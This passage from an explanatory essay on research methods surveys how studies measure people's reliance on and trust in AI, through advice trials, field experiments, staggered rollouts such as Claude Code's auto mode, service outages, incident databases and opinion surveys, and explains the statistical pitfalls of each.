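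The 75.6% also doesn't show how much the AI changed what people did. If it advises 100 people to exercise more and 75 do so, but 60 would have done so anyway, the advice affected 15 of them. The control group doesn't show how many people would have acted anyway, because its advice was about hobbies. But before the random assignment, every participant had chosen one of the three personal topics and answered questions about it. A future study could ask them at that stage which steps they were considering, then ask both groups later which steps they had taken.

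In a stronger comparison within the trial, the researchers randomly gave the model access to some participants' personal details and questionnaire answers. Weeks later, 77.7% of participants whose information the model had seen reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The effect is small and uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about zero to eight points), but it links a specific property of an AI system to people's reported behaviour.

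Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people did not become more selective when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader had rated as high-stakes. This would be worrying if the advice was bad, but following good advice about a serious problem is sensible. A filter flagged potentially harmful messages and had the model rewrite them. After checking the flagged messages by hand, the researchers judged only 0.09% of all the model's messages to be potentially harmful. Participants therefore had few chances to follow harmful advice, so the trial can't show how many would have done so. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised AI, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

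All groups filled in the same questionnaires about mood, health and social life before the conversation, straight afterwards and at the follow-up, so the results on well-being don't depend on whether people remembered following the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

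People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Every group talked to the AI, so the trial can't show whether doing so was better or worse than not talking to it.

### Field experiments

In a field experiment, researchers randomly vary something in work that people are already doing, then compare the results. The Swedish trial of breast screening with and without AI support is an example. Luettgau and colleagues, by contrast, arranged a conversation that participants might not otherwise have had.

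This kind of comparison requires that one group's use of AI doesn't affect the other group. If the same radiologist reads some images with AI and others without, she may apply what she learns from the AI's marks to the images she reads without it. The difference between the two groups' results would then be smaller than it should be.

Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning whole hospitals or offices, but that gives them much less information. If they assign 20 offices with 50 staff each, and the results of people in the same office have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 staff provide about as much information as 290 people assigned individually.

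Better results with AI don't show that people rely on it appropriately. Radiologists might find more cancers overall but miss some that they would have noticed if the AI hadn't marked the scan as normal. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers still need ground truth and an unaided baseline.

### Rollouts and outages as natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes learn from changes they didn't arrange, such as a staggered rollout, in which a company introduces a feature to some users before others. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user about each. From 14 August 2026, auto mode was the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans, but it remained optional on the Enterprise plan.

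Comparing people who choose auto mode with people who don't would be misleading. Anthropic reports that, among business adopters, auto mode users complete about 25% more code submissions. Those users may already have been more productive, or may have had more of the routine work that suits automation.

A rollout allows a better comparison. Suppose teams on the plans that got the new default first had to undo 6% of their code changes in July and 8% in September, while Enterprise teams had to undo 4% and then 5%. The first group's rate rose by two percentage points and the second's by one, so the estimated effect of the new default is one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, doesn't require the groups to start at the same level, but it assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the new default.

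That assumption could easily fail. A new model released in August might help large companies more than individual programmers, and some Enterprise customers may have switched to auto mode early. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the months before the change. They should also include everyone on the plans that changed first, even those who switched auto mode off, because leaving them out would bring back the problem that users choose their own mode. The comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic had changed customers' plans in random order.

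A change of default can also show whether earlier behaviour reflected trust. If people who never chose auto mode leave it on once it becomes the default, distrust was probably not the main reason they had not used it, and they may never have looked at the setting.

Service outages let researchers study how people work when they lose access to AI. A researcher could compare the error rates of insurance staff on days when their AI assistant is unavailable with the same staff's error rates on nearby days when it works. If the staff make mistakes on 4% of claims with the assistant and 3% without it, the AI may be introducing errors that they fail to catch.

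The researcher has to assume that days with an outage are otherwise like days without one. But systems often fail when demand is high, so staff may also be busier during an outage. They might paste difficult claims into another chatbot or postpone them until the assistant returns. Postponing them would lower the staff's error rate for a reason unrelated to trust. The researcher could look for a rise in difficult claims on the following days and ask staff what they used instead of the assistant.

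A short outage of an AI assistant mainly shows how people cope with a sudden interruption. If they process 30% fewer claims during the outage, they depend on the assistant for speed, as they might depend on email. This is overreliance only if the assistant also leads them into mistakes.

### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to track overreliance through incident reports. They gave three language models the title and description of each of 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. They counted a report as a case of overreliance if all three models judged that people had relied on an AI without adequate checking. Of the reports, 147 (11%) met this criterion, and the number of such reports rose as AI became more widely used.

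One of the researchers classified 100 of the reports without seeing the models' labels and chose the same label for 78. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after adjusting for chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The researchers describe this agreement as moderate and the labels as suitable only for showing broad trends.

The paper also describes this check inconsistently. It first states that half of the 100 reports came from those the models had labelled as overreliance, but its results give the share as 37%. If the 37% is correct and the reports were otherwise chosen at random, about 17% of the reports the models had labelled as something else were actually cases of overreliance. Across the whole database, that would be about 208 missed cases, and the true total would be roughly 310 instead of 147.

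The database doesn't include how many times people used AI or how often the AI was wrong. This is a bigger problem than any errors in the labels, and correcting those errors would not solve it. The hypothetical figures below show why both numbers matter.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported overreliance incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Uses of AI | 2 million | 20 million |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 10% | 1% |
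| Incidents per million uses | 5 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per 100,000 wrong answers | 5 | 15 |

The number of incidents tripled, even though using AI became safer. When the AI was wrong, people were also three times as likely as before to suffer a reported incident. This could mean that people were checking less, that the remaining errors were harder to spot, or that journalists had become more interested in them. A count of incidents is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

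Ibrahim and colleagues also use the share of all reports that involve overreliance, but this doesn't solve the problem. The share can fall simply because reports of AI-generated scams increase. Incident reports are more useful for showing how overreliance happens. For example, a case in which lawyers filed invented citations gives researchers a realistic error to plant in an experiment.

### Repeated opinion surveys

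Annual national surveys that repeat the same question about trust in AI have similar gaps. Suppose 60% of people who use AI every week say they trust it, compared with 20% of everyone else. If weekly users grow from 30% to 60% of the population and neither group changes its views, overall trust rises from 32% to 44%. A newspaper might report that people are coming to trust AI more, although only the share who use it weekly has changed. Publishing the results separately for users and non-users would help, although people who start using AI may have trusted it more to begin with.

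Surveys also don't measure the accuracy of the systems people have in mind. A 12-point rise in trust might be too small if those systems have improved a lot, or too large if people now use them for harder questions. People may also think of different products when asked about "AI" from one year to the next.

A more useful survey would ask people which system they used most recently, what they used it for and what percentage of its answers to such questions they expect to be right. Researchers could then test that system on a sample of similar questions and compare its accuracy with people's expectations. They would need to repeat the test with each survey, because a company can replace the model without changing the product's name.
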